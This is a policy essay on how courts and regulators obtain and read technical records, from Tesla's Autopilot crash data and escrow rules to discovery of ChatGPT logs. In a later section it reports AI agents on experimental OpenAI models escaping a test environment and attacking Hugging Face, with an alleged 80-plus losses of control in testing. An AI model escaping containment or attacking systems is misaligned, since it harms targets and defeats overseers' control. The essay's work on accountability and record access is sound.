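On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and looked away from the road to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

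Washington Post journalists Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" immediately after the crash, including what its cameras had detected. After Tesla's server confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did.

About two months later, a police investigator took the car's media unit and Autopilot computer to a Tesla service center for a meeting that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told the investigator that the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. An expert for the plaintiffs said that switching the computer on was risky because it could start an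 automatic software update and endanger the stored data.

By 2024 the plaintiffs were preparing for trial without the snapshot. They got the two units back from the police and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart and copying their data. He says Tesla proposed switching on the computer to see what it held, and that he objected because this could destroy evidence. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for him to access the data. He worked from a forensic copy, which duplicates a device's contents without altering the original, and within minutes he found the data marked for deletion and the confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

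Over the next few days, he turned the data into an annotated video. It showed the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at 62 mph. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that the video proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that it showed the car failing to warn him that the road was ending. Once both sides could read the record, they could argue about responsibility instead of what the car had detected.

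The two sides still disagreed about why Tesla had not produced the data earlier. Tesla said in court that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. That is hard to reconcile with the testimony of one of its Autopilot engineers, who said that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in the central database. Smith called Tesla "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers said that too much had gone wrong for it to be an accident. Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla's failure to produce the data was intentional, but ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving it.

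In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks the award down into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked Bloom to set the verdict aside and called the dispute over the data irrelevant. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

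Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and reports that the Chamber and other business groups filed a brief in July asking the court to vacate the verdict. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment overturned. If the court upholds it, they want punitive damages capped at about $128 million, three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

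The tool duty would have done little for the plaintiffs. Part 563 does not cover the camera detections in the snapshot, so a tool could comply without reading them. Even a tool that could read snapshots might have skipped one the car had marked for deletion. The plaintiffs needed someone who knew how the computer stored its files, and a copy of those files made before anything overwrote them. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today, because Tesla has tightened its controls. If he is right, future plaintiffs will depend more on what a court can make Tesla hand over in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial.

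### Recorders for automated driving

Other governments have gone further than the United States in requiring recorders. Under UN Regulation No. 160, all new cars and vans in Europe have needed an event data recorder since July 2024. A later version of the regulation added data elements for modern safety technologies. China, Japan and South Korea have their own rules. In comments to NHTSA, SAE, an engineering standards body, compared these rules and found that they all require at least five seconds of pre-crash data at two readings per second. The comparison doesn't show whether any of these governments also requires manufacturers to supply a reading tool.

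A separate type of recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving, is meant to show whether a person or the car was driving. The UN's vehicle regulators recommend it, and the parts supplier Bosch suggested it to NHTSA as a way to find out who was in control before a crash. The NTSB could not have determined this from the 15 elements alone.

A group within the engineering association IEEE has urged NHTSA to adopt the group's standard for these recorders, IEEE 1616.1, which locks crash data with encrypted digital keys. The group's stated aim is to stop strangers from deleting or copying the data through the diagnostic port, while still letting the owner and anyone with a legal right of access read it. NHTSA went ahead in 2026 with the delay that the group had opposed. A lock like this could protect a record from tampering, but an investigator would then need a key as well as a tool.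 A law that required the lock would therefore also have to specify who must provide the key.

### What the manufacturer still controls

Part 563's duty to put a reading tool on sale works for an ordinary crash. A competent outsider with the tool can tell how fast the car was going and whether the brake was on, without the manufacturer's help. Both sides in a lawsuit can also use the same tool because it is on sale, which the rival experts in the Costa Concordia trial could not do.

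The rule fails the same test for a car that was driving itself, because the manufacturer decides whether the tool can show what the automated system did. A similar rule for AI agents could fail in the same way if it required developers to sell a viewer for only a short list of log fields, such as the time, the name of the tool and any error code. The fictional bank's regulator could buy the viewer and see that the agent had called `rlx_hold`, but not which arguments the agent had passed or what they meant.

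A longer list would help, although a regulator would have to keep updating it as systems changed. A more durable solution, suggested by the trade associations' request in the crash recorder rulemaking, would be to require the tool to read whatever the product stores. Companies would object, as GM did, that this exposes trade secrets. But they often already have the necessary software. Tesla had a program that could read the Williston car's memory card, but investigators had difficulty because only Tesla could use it.

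## Depositing source code and file formats with a third party

A company can deposit a copy of its software or documents with a third party in advance, so that investigators do not have to depend on the company as they depended on Tesla after the Williston crash. This arrangement is called escrow. Businesses that buy software often ask for it in case the supplier closes.

An escrow scheme has five parts: the material the company deposits, the third party that holds it, the person responsible for updating it, the events that trigger its release, and someone able to use it afterwards. The scheme can fail at any of these. A complete copy of a program is little help if it is two versions old, if the holder has no authority to release it, or if nobody outside the company can run it.

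### Brokers' electronic records

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires stockbrokers to preserve records of their orders, trades and accounts, generally for three or six years. In 1997 it amended Rule 17a-4 to let them use electronic storage, which at the time mostly meant optical disks such as CD-ROMs. An examiner might not be able to read such a disk, so paragraph (f) required the broker to keep up to date all the information needed to access its records and indexes, and to provide it promptly on request. The broker could instead place in escrow, and keep current, the file format of the storage media, the format of each type of field, the source code and the accompanying documentation.

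According to SEC (1997), this condition was meant for cases in which the broker had closed, refused to cooperate with an investigation or indexed the disk badly. Escrow suits all three cases, but brokers could instead promise to supply the information on request, and that promise was of little use once a broker had closed or stopped cooperating. The rule also did not specify who could hold an escrow deposit or what would trigger its release, and it did not require anyone to check that the deposited code could read a disk.

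A separate requirement made up for some of this. A broker that kept any records only in electronic form needed a third party that could download them. The third party filed a written undertaking with the industry body that supervised the broker, promising to give SEC staff whatever information they needed to download the records. It also promised that if the broker failed to produce a readable copy, it would produce one once it had the disk.

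The brokers' trade association complained that the undertaking and the escrow provision duplicated each other. The SEC disagreed, because it intended the undertaking as a backup. In practice the undertaking was probably the stronger protection, since it applied whichever option the broker had chosen and bound someone who already knew how to read the records.

### Why the SEC removed the escrow option

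In its 2021 proposal to update the rule, the SEC wanted to remove the escrow option because it was based on storage media such as optical disks, and because a third party holding the information could be a cybersecurity risk.

The first reason is weak as stated. A reader needs to know the field formats whether the records are on a disk or a server, and as recently as 2019 the SEC had included the same escrow option in its rules for dealers in security-based swaps, a type of derivative. The SEC supported the reason better elsewhere in the proposal, where it said that modern records may be encrypted and password-protected, so producing them may take the cooperation of someone who knows how to access them. An examiner could take an optical disk to another computer, but couldn't use a format document to get into a locked server.

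How much the second reason matters depends on what is deposited. A list of field formats is of little use to a thief who doesn't have the records, but source code and login details could help the thief get them.

SEC (2022) reports that nobody commented on the removal, which took effect with the final rule. The lack of comments suggests, but doesn't prove, that few brokers relied on the option.

NCC Group, a security company, was among those who objected when the SEC proposed replacing the third party with a senior officer of the broker. It argued that an independent route to the records gave brokers a clear incentive to cooperate from the start. The SEC kept the third party as an option, but a broker can now designate one of its own executives instead. The executive can appoint up to two employees as substitutes and three specialists to help retrieve records, which answers the industry's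 complaint that no senior person at a large firm knows every password. But if a broker that has designated an executive refuses to cooperate, the SEC may have to rely on that executive for the records.

Under the final rule, a cloud company that stores a broker's records can give a limited undertaking only if the broker can access the records without the company's help. In it, the company promises to help the SEC reach the records as far as it is able and not to obstruct access. A cloud company that has to decrypt the records first must give the older, broader undertaking to supply complete copies itself.

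### The CFTC's source-code repository

In December 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, tried to secure access to automated trading code by proposing Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). Among other things, the rule would have required each covered firm to keep a "source code repository" with a copy of all the code it used for trading and a history of who had changed it, when and why. National Law Review's *CFTC Issues Sweeping Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Automated Trading* explains that the repository would have come under the ordinary rule on business records, which are open to any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department.

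Some commenters thought Regulation AT would collect the industry's code in one place. In *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), the CFTC replied that it had never intended this and that each firm would keep its own code. Regulation AT was therefore a duty to preserve code and hand it over, not an escrow requirement. But the arguments against it also apply to escrow, because they concern what happens when an outsider gets hold of a company's code.

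Several commenters argued that regulators would find the code unintelligible or that the CFTC lacked the resources to understand it. Others said that code alone would not explain a trade, since the cause might be a piece of market data or a changed setting. Participants at a CFTC meeting suggested that log files would help find the cause. But the advocacy group Better Markets argued that without the code, regulators faced the "impossible task" of reconstructing a manipulative algorithm from market data.

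The CFTC accepted the point about logs. Its revised proposal of November 2016 would have made firms keep their code, settings, change histories and log files for five years, with systems to retrieve and display them promptly. But firms would have had to keep only the logs and change histories they already generated in the ordinary course of business, and they would not have had to provide anyone to explain the code to a CFTC analyst who couldn't understand it.

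The revision also made the code harder to obtain. The CFTC would have needed either a subpoena or a "special call", a demand that the commissioners had to approve. Giancarlo (2016) still objected in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, pointing out that the CFTC could already subpoena source code. He argued that a special call would be no faster, since both needed a vote, but would deprive the code's owner of the chance to challenge the demand.

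Giancarlo also expected the code to attract hackers. Intruders had taken 21.5 million personnel records from another federal agency, and a denial-of-service attack had crashed the CFTC's own servers the week before. He wanted the rule to commit the CFTC to specific precautions, such as reading code only at the owner's premises or on computers with no internet connection, and returning it afterwards. The CFTC had mentioned on-site inspection and offline computers as possibilities, but left them out of the rule's text. It should have included them, because they would have met much of the security objection without hindering investigators much.

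CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) withdrew the proposed rule by three votes to two and rejected any duty to produce source code without a subpoena. The withdrawal also ended the proposed duty to preserve source code, although the fiercest opposition had been to the terms of access. MFA, a trade association that disliked the idea of a repository, supported requiring firms to preserve source code and track material changes to it. Regulators can still subpoena a firm's code, but the rule would also have required the firm to keep the version from the day in question.

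### Voting machines in North Carolina

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Voting systems* requires voting machine vendors to place their source code in escrow with an independent agent approved by the State Board of Elections. The deposit must also include the scripts and instructions for turning the code into a working program, the design documents and a list of the programmers responsible. The state adopted this scheme in 2005 after losing more than 4,000 votes, according to *North Carolina Certifies Voting Machine Vendors* (Carlson, 2005).

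The vendor must notify the board of any change to the deposited items. The vendor's chief executive must swear that the deposit matches the machines in use, and ensure that it continues to match. Willfully violating these requirements is a felony, and so is changing the code in a working machine without notice. These penalties give those responsible a strong reason to keep the deposit current, whereas the SEC's rule left it to the broker to do so.

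The law also lets election officials, the state's technology department, party chairs and the county buying the machines ask to examine the deposited material. Party chairs must ask at least 90 days before early voting starts, according to the regulation published by GreenInfo. Under a companion section of the North Carolina General Assembly's election law, the county receives the source code itself only if the vendor goes bankrupt or fails to repair or update the software as agreed.

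The scheme began badly. Diebold, a voting machine manufacturer, sued for an exemption from it in November 2005. Diebold argued that it could not deposit everything because it relied on other companies' software, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposed it in court. The judge dismissed the case. The elections board then approved all the vendors anyway. In *Board of Elections Ignores Rules to Escrow Code, Identify Programmers*, EFF accused the board of flouting the law.

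By the end of December, Diebold and its competitor Sequoia had both withdrawn from the state. Computerwoche's *Vendor pulls e-voting systems from certification in US state* reported that only one vendor was left. The law is still in force, so the state has been able to keep the requirement, although it initially drove away most suppliers.

The same problem had come up in Regulation AT with other companies' software. Many traders license their systems from vendors that do not show them the code. The CFTC's revision would still have held the trader responsible for handing over the code, which Giancarlo considered unworkable because the trader had no control over it. It would be better to put the duty on whoever wrote the software.

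### What an AI developer could deposit

Most AI products also combine the work of several companies. The fictional bank wrote the tool `rlx_hold` and the codes `st` and `rsn`, but another company trained the model. A sensible rule would require each company to deposit its own part. The bank can explain K2, but if it had licensed a closed model, it could not deposit the tokenizer, just as Diebold could not deposit its suppliers' code.

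Format documents are the best candidates for escrow. A tokenizer, a prompt template and a list of field codes take up little space, and an outsider can use them on an ordinary computer. They also remain necessary for the records they describe, since decoding a log in ten years will still require the tokenizer version that produced it. The duty should therefore be to add each new version and keep the old ones, recording the dates each was in use. A holder that took "keep current" to mean replacing old files would destroy the ones an investigator needed for earlier records.

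The security risk is modest, given that OpenAI has published these items for gpt-oss. A developer of a closed model could object that disclosing its template would help attackers imitate the markers that separate instructions from other text. The developer could reasonably ask for limits on who sees the deposit, but this concern hardly justifies refusing to make one.

Interpretability tools, which describe what a model's activations represent, are a less certain case. Researchers train some of them on one model's activations, and these tools may be unreliable on the next version. A deposited tool would remain useful for the old version, but only while somebody can still run that version to recompute its activations.

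The weights are the most dangerous thing to deposit. Anyone who stole them could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and an escrow agent holding several companies' weights would be an obvious target. The agent would also need a lot of specialized hardware to run them. Depositing the code that serves a large model to customers is also risky, because it could show an attacker where the defences are. That code changes often and depends on the developer's own machines and other companies' software, so a copy would soon be out of date and few outsiders could get it working.

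The CFTC's proposed approach is better for weights and serving code. The company would preserve each version on its own premises, and the regulator would inspect it there. The developer could deposit a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string that would change if anyone altered the file. The regulator could then check that the preserved weights were the ones the developer had registered, without the agent holding them. This check would rely on the developer to register the right file, just as North Carolina relies on a chief executive's oath.

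Encryption keys are also poor candidates for deposit, since one stolen key might open many customers' records. An alternative is a rule like the SEC's for cloud companies, under which Anthropic would have to produce readable copies of its customers' encrypted reasoning traces but could keep the key.

The events that trigger release should also depend on the material. A regulator investigating a company that is still in business can't wait for it to go bankrupt, so the regulator should be able to consult format documents whenever it has a record to read. A demand for source code could require a subpoena, as the CFTC's critics wanted. A separate provision should cover cases where a developer goes bankrupt or retires a model, because a duty to preserve weights on the company's premises offers little protection once the company has left them.

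Regulators should also test the deposit by having an outsider use it to read a recent record, much as British airlines regularly check their flight recorders. In the bank's case, the outsider would probably get stuck on the misleading name `rlx_hold`. The tool's source code would clear this up if the bank had deposited it. If not, a list of programmers like North Carolina's would give the regulator the name of the engineer to call.

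## Translating records on demand and building new tools

Most investigators have no escrow deposit to consult. They have a record, or know that a company has one, and need a court order or an agency's own powers to make the company help them read it. American and British law allows considerable compulsion, but how it applies is much less clear when nobody has yet built the tool needed to read the record.

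### Rule 34

Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs requests for documents and data in American federal lawsuits. InterPARES Trust's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedures* quotes the rule as covering information stored in any medium, if necessary "after translation by the responding party into a reasonably usable form". The company that has the records is the responding party, so it must do any translating.

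The idea dates from 1970, when often only the owner's computer could read the owner's data. The committee that drafts the rules explained it in a note, a draft of which U.S. Courts publishes. If the requesting side can make practical use of the data only through the respondent's devices, a court may require the respondent to translate the data with those devices. In 1970 this usually meant supplying a printout. In the final note, the committee added that the court can make the requesting side pay. It also allowed for cases in which the requesting side needs to check the electronic source itself, as Piccinelli and Gubian wanted to do with the Costa Concordia's recorder.

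If a request doesn't specify the form of delivery, another part of the rule, quoted in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 34*, lets the company choose between the form in which it ordinarily keeps the data and a reasonably usable form. The fictional bank could therefore begin by sending its 22 numbers, if that is how it stores its log. Under a 2006 committee note, companies can't convert data into a form that is harder to use than the original, and they may have to provide a reasonable amount of technical support or information about their software.

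The "reasonably usable" standard may or may not require the bank to explain its field codes. A judge might decide that a log full of unexplained entries like `"rsn":"K2"` is not usable. The bank could argue that the log is valid JSON and that its own engineers work with it in that form. If the bank's argument succeeded, the other side would have to use other discovery rules to find out what K2 means. Rule 33 lets it send written questions, and Rule 30(b)(6) lets it make the bank prepare a witness to testify about the codes.

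Courts generally hold that Rule 34 reaches only what already exists, so a party need not create a new document for its opponent. Florence-Marie Cooper, a judge in California, considered this limit in two cases. In 2002, film studios suing the maker of the ReplayTV video recorder persuaded a magistrate judge to order the company to start collecting data on what its customers watched. Cooper reversed the order because the data had never existed. In 2007, studios wanted server logs from TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site that had logging switched off. Its servers held the information the logs would have recorded in working memory for a few hours, and Cooper upheld an order to save it and hand it over.

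While a model is running, its activations are briefly held in memory, like TorrentSpy's data, so a court might order a developer to save some of them from then on. For a conversation that is over, the developer would have to run the model again on the stored tokens to reproduce its activations, and neither case settles whether that would be translating a record or creating one.

### Source code for tax software

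The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a similar problem when a tax return was produced by a program its examiners can't see. The IRS can issue a summons for a taxpayer's books, papers, records and "other data", and in the 1990s it tried to use this power to get the program too.

Norwest, a bank holding company with more than 300 subsidiaries, prepared their combined tax return with Tax Director, software licensed from the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen licensed the same software to hundreds of companies, and Quimbee's *United States v. Norwest Corp* notes that it contained no data about any particular taxpayer. The IRS issued a summons for the software, and especially its underlying code, to see how Norwest had computed complex figures such as its allocations. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS Wants Companys Tax Return Software*, Norwest and Andersen made considerable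 efforts to supply other files and software. In *United States of America v. Norwest Corporation*, Judge Beam (1997) wrote the federal appeals court's opinion enforcing the summons, the first time a court had ordered a taxpayer to hand over the software used to prepare its return.

Congress changed the starting point a year later. The U.S. Code's *Special procedures for summonses for computer software*, section 7612 of the tax code, bars the IRS from summoning the source code of tax software unless it meets three conditions:

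- The IRS can't reasonably check the item on the return from the taxpayer's records, or by running the finished program with its data.
- It has identified with reasonable specificity which part of the code it needs.
- It has determined that its need outweighs the risk of exposing trade secrets.

The limits do not apply to criminal tax investigations, or to software that a taxpayer developed mainly for its own use.

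It is sensible to demand records first, then working access, and source code only if neither is enough. The software's owner also has a reason to cooperate at the second stage. If the IRS formally requests the finished program and its data and doesn't receive them within 180 days, the law treats the first two conditions as met.

Section 7612 also contains most of the precautions that Giancarlo wanted for trading code. The source code stays at the owner's place of business unless the owner or a court allows its removal. Outside experts must agree not to help develop similar software for two years. The IRS advised its staff in a legal memorandum to follow these safeguards even when they want access only to a program custom-designed for the taxpayer and not to its source code.

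The same sequence would work less well for an AI agent. An examiner who reaches the last stage with a tax program can find the rule for each allocation in its source code. But a language model's behaviour comes from its weights, so the code that runs it contains no rule about when to lift a fraud hold. Working access is therefore likely to be more useful than source code, except for the scaffolding and tools such as `rlx_hold`, which programmers wrote as ordinary code.

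### Keys, existing tools and the San Bernardino iPhone

An investigator who can't read a record could ask the company to hand over a key or tool it already has, to use that key or tool itself and hand over the result, or to write new software. Criminal investigators have made all three kinds of request.

In Britain, Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 covers keys that already exist. An investigator, usually with a judge's permission, can serve a notice on someone who has the key to protected data. The notice must be proportionate, and the investigator must have no other reasonably practicable way to read the data. The recipient can normally choose whether to surrender the key or use it to supply the data in readable form. The notice can require the key itself only in special circumstances. Someone who knowingly disobeys can go to prison for up to two years, or up to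 five in cases involving national security or child indecency.

The Act's definition of a key includes algorithms and any other data that helps make the protected data intelligible, which would arguably cover a tokenizer. But restoring the data to its condition before encryption is enough, so a company could comply by decrypting the bank's log without explaining `rlx_hold`.

The US Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone companies to design their networks so that police with a court order can intercept calls. A company is responsible for decrypting a customer's messages only if it provided the encryption and "possesses the information necessary to decrypt the communication". CALEA exempts information services, so it probably doesn't apply to AI developers, but it offers a clear test. Under that test, Anthropic would have to decrypt the reasoning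 traces it sends to customers, because it encrypted them and has the key. OpenAI would not have to decrypt content stored under keys that only its customers hold.

The FBI's dispute with Apple was over software that Apple would have had to create. In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone 5C that one of them had used, but did not know the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to provide "reasonable technical assistance" by writing a version of the phone's operating system that would disable the erase function, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter passcodes electronically. Apple could keep the software on its own premises and give the FBI remote access to the phone.

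The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders in support of their other powers. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make the New York Telephone Company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. The company already used such recording devices in its own business. Apple argued that it had no equivalent software, and that writing it would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It also argued that the software would endanger other iPhones, that forcing it to write code was compelled speech that violated the First Amendment, and that Congress had chosen in CALEA not to give the government this power. The government replied that Apple regularly wrote software as part of its business and that the order concerned a single phone.

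No court resolved the argument. In March the FBI got into the phone with an outside party's help and dropped the case. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had not asked all of its own specialists for help before going to court, and that a contractor was already close to a solution. A condition like the first one in section 7612 would have required the FBI to check for other ways into the phone first.

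In a Brooklyn drug case the same winter, the government sought an order requiring Apple to bypass the passcode on an older iPhone. Apple could do this and had done it for investigators many times, but Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused the order, finding that the All Writs Act did not authorize it. Apple's burden was much smaller in Brooklyn, so the two disputes suggest that legal authority matters more than the amount of work. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 provides that authority by allowing the government to require telecommunications operators to build and maintain the ability to remove encryption they have applied themselves.

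Apple's best objection is also weaker for AI logs. Software that defeats one iPhone's passcode limit could help someone defeat others, but a program that turns the bank's tokens into text doesn't weaken any security protection.

### The ChatGPT logs

The largest test of how these rules apply to AI records is the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York. The New York Times sued in December 2023, and other publishers followed. They wanted to know how much of their work was in OpenAI's training data and how often ChatGPT reproduced it.

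Much of what is public about the dispute over access comes from the publishers' motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026), which is partly redacted and argues one side. According to the motion, OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it did "not currently have tools to search" the training data efficiently. It instead offered a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search the data on OpenAI's laptops. The court agreed and ordered working access to the data rather than a translation of it.

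The publishers reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches in progress. According to the publishers, OpenAI's engineers later erased the publishers' programs and results from one of the machines. The publishers then spent three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

The dispute over ChatGPT's conversation logs directly raised the question of whether a developer must build new tools. OpenAI keeps recent logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes or compresses them. In May 2025 Vincent Monaco, who testified on OpenAI's behalf, declared that it had no way to search a large set of decompressed logs for particular content and would have to design a custom system. The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations but accepted 20 million. Monaco estimated that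 removing personal details from the smaller sample would take three to four weeks, with one engineer spending a fifth of their time on it, or about four days' work in total.

OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample and proposed to search it for the publishers' content and produce only what it found. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all the conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed her orders in January 2026, as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. The publishers could therefore choose their own searches instead of relying on OpenAI's.

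OpenAI had argued that the court should first narrow the sample to what was relevant. The publishers pointed to a case in which music companies had obtained five million prompts and outputs from Anthropic. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) replied that Anthropic had handed over the data voluntarily, so the judge in that case never had to decide whether a court could order unfiltered production.

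The first version OpenAI delivered, in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation, which OpenAI had applied with an AI tool. Wang called the data "unusable" at a hearing in January, and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions a week later. The publishers say the remaining redactions still hide some of their names and web domains, which makes searching harder.

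OpenAI also told the publishers that it did not "have documentation detailing the meaning of all the fields in conversation logs". Rule 34 has a serious weakness here, because it does not require parties to create new documents. A company that never wrote a list of its field codes therefore does not have to write one for its opponent. An airline, by contrast, must already have such a document for its flight recorders.

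Wang did compel OpenAI to share its expertise, by ordering a second deposition of Monaco, the company's official witness. She found that he had been inadequately prepared for his first deposition, in January 2026, and that OpenAI's lawyers had obstructed the questioning. According to the News Plaintiffs, the second deposition, in April, revealed that OpenAI had already built tools to search its training data, remove personal details from conversations and test for copied text. By June 2023, it had also assembled 78 million conversations with personal details removed. The work was part of an internal effort called Project Giraffe.

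If this is right, the court spent two years treating a request to run existing tools as a request to build new ones. OpenAI had told the court that the Giraffe analysis addressed a different question from the publishers', though a closely related one. It also argued that the 78 million conversations were unrepresentative. When the court ordered OpenAI to produce them, the company said they had been available in the inspection environment since April 2025. The publishers suspect that OpenAI either buried the dataset or did not realize it was there. Either way, the publishers seem to have had access to the most useful file in the case for a year without recognizing it. An index of each dataset's contents would have prevented that.

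The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to find that the logs show substantial copying. OpenAI answered that the publishers' case was weakening and that they were trying to invade the privacy of uninvolved users (MTSU, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In July, Wang asked the two sides to propose a timetable for the remaining briefs (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times*, 2026). In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the main claims should go to trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

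### Subpoenas after the Hugging Face attack

State attorneys general are now demanding records of what AI agents did. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Alabama's attorney general opened a consumer protection investigation and demanded all documents related to the attack, with a deadline of 14 September.

The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) requires OpenAI to supply the passwords needed to open its files and "a key to all abbreviations used in the Documents". If a database runs on proprietary software, OpenAI must also provide any keys and instructions needed to review it, and keep the database's original functions working.

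These look like standard instructions for office files, since the same appendix asks for most documents as images of letter-sized pages. They would still help a great deal in reading an agent's log. An abbreviation key for the bank's records would explain `st`, `rsn` and K2, and might reveal that "rlx" is short for "relax". The instruction is not limited to keys that already exist, so OpenAI could object that it would have to create a new document. A court would then have to decide whether a list of abbreviations counts as part of the translation. It should count, because it adds only what the record's authors meant.

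According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, OpenAI said publicly that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would share a technical report with the relevant authorities. Such a report would not replace the records.

California served its own subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. If these allegations are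 accurate, California is still trying to obtain the records and has not yet had to work out how to read them.

The lawsuit gives the state stronger tools for getting records, but they take time. Under California's rules, a plaintiff must normally wait ten days after serving the lawsuit before demanding records, and the defendant then has 30 days to respond, so formal answers are unlikely before the end of December. California's version of Rule 34 keeps the old language about translating data "through detection devices" into a reasonably usable form, but makes the side demanding the data pay the reasonable cost. That cost would be trivial for a few log files, but the parties could dispute it if the records covered hundreds of agents working over several days.

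### Where translating ends and building begins

Work on a record can be treated as translation, even if it requires writing a program, when two competent people given the same record and company documents would produce the same result. If the result depends on choices the company never made when it created the record, the work produces new evidence.

A database query is plainly translation. Suppose the regulator asks the bank how often its agent called `rlx_hold` in March with `st` set to 4. The resulting table is new, but every figure in it comes from existing entries. American courts regularly order companies to produce such reports, as a magistrate judge in California observed in a 2013 dispute between Apple and Samsung. The company may write the query badly or too narrowly, so the regulator should see the query and the list of fields, and be able to run its own queries.

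A new log parser is a harder case under current law. The parser splits a log into messages, converts tokens to text and replaces codes such as K2 with their meanings. Rule 34 requires translation and does not specify that the translator must already exist, but the 1970 note refers to the respondent's own devices, and a company could argue that it has no device for this job. The parser counts as translation under the test of the two competent people because it adds labor but no judgment, much like the scripts that Piccinelli and Gubian wrote to unpack the Costa Concordia's files.

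A court should usually order the company to hand over its format documents, and the investigator should write the parser. An outsider who has the tokenizer, the prompt template and the field codes can write the program in a few days, and can check it because they wrote it. If the company lacks a list of field codes, as OpenAI told the publishers it did, the court should order it to write one. This would take its engineers some time, but nobody else can do it. The court should order the company to build the whole parser only if the format is so complicated that explaining it would be more work than writing the software.

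Training an interpretability tool from scratch means building a new tool rather than translating records. A developer might, for example, train a second model to describe the first model's activations. Two research teams could choose different training data and tool sizes, and get different descriptions of the same activations. Unlike the bank's codes, activations have no author who could say which team was right. At least for a leading model, the tool would also cost far more than the few weeks' work by up to ten people that Apple estimated.

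Such an order would be a bad idea even if it were lawful, because the company under investigation would make all the choices. A better route is Rule 34, which lets the requesting side "inspect, copy, test, or sample" what the company has, which could include a model's weights. The investigator's experts could then train their own tool on the developer's premises. Experience with the ChatGPT sandbox suggests that the court should settle practical terms in advance, including which software the experts can install, who can stop a running job, and who keeps a backup of the results.

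If the developer has already trained an interpretability tool, a court can treat it like any other existing tool and order the developer to run it or give the investigator access. But as the argument over Project Giraffe showed, an outsider can't tell whether a request requires building something new unless the company discloses what it has already built. Courts and agencies could ask at the start for a sworn list of the tools the company's staff use to search or interpret its records. A company might respond by building fewer tools, but it would then have trouble investigating its own failures.

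## Duties to explain algorithms in platform law

Sometimes only a company's staff know what a record means, as with the fictional bank's `rlx_hold`. In American lawsuits, the other side can get this knowledge by questioning a witness, as the news publishers did with OpenAI's witness. European and British laws on online platforms let regulators demand it directly by ordering a company to explain how its algorithms work.

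### Explanations under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month. The European Commission enforces these duties. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists Meta, TikTok and X among the companies covered, and reports that the Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026. The duties start four months after the Commission designates a service, so they should apply to OpenAI from December. OpenAI may argue that they apply only when ChatGPT searches the web.

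The central provision is Article 40(3), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. It requires a company to explain, on request, the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithmic systems, including the recommender systems that choose what each user sees. The request can come only from the Commission or the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the company has its EU base.

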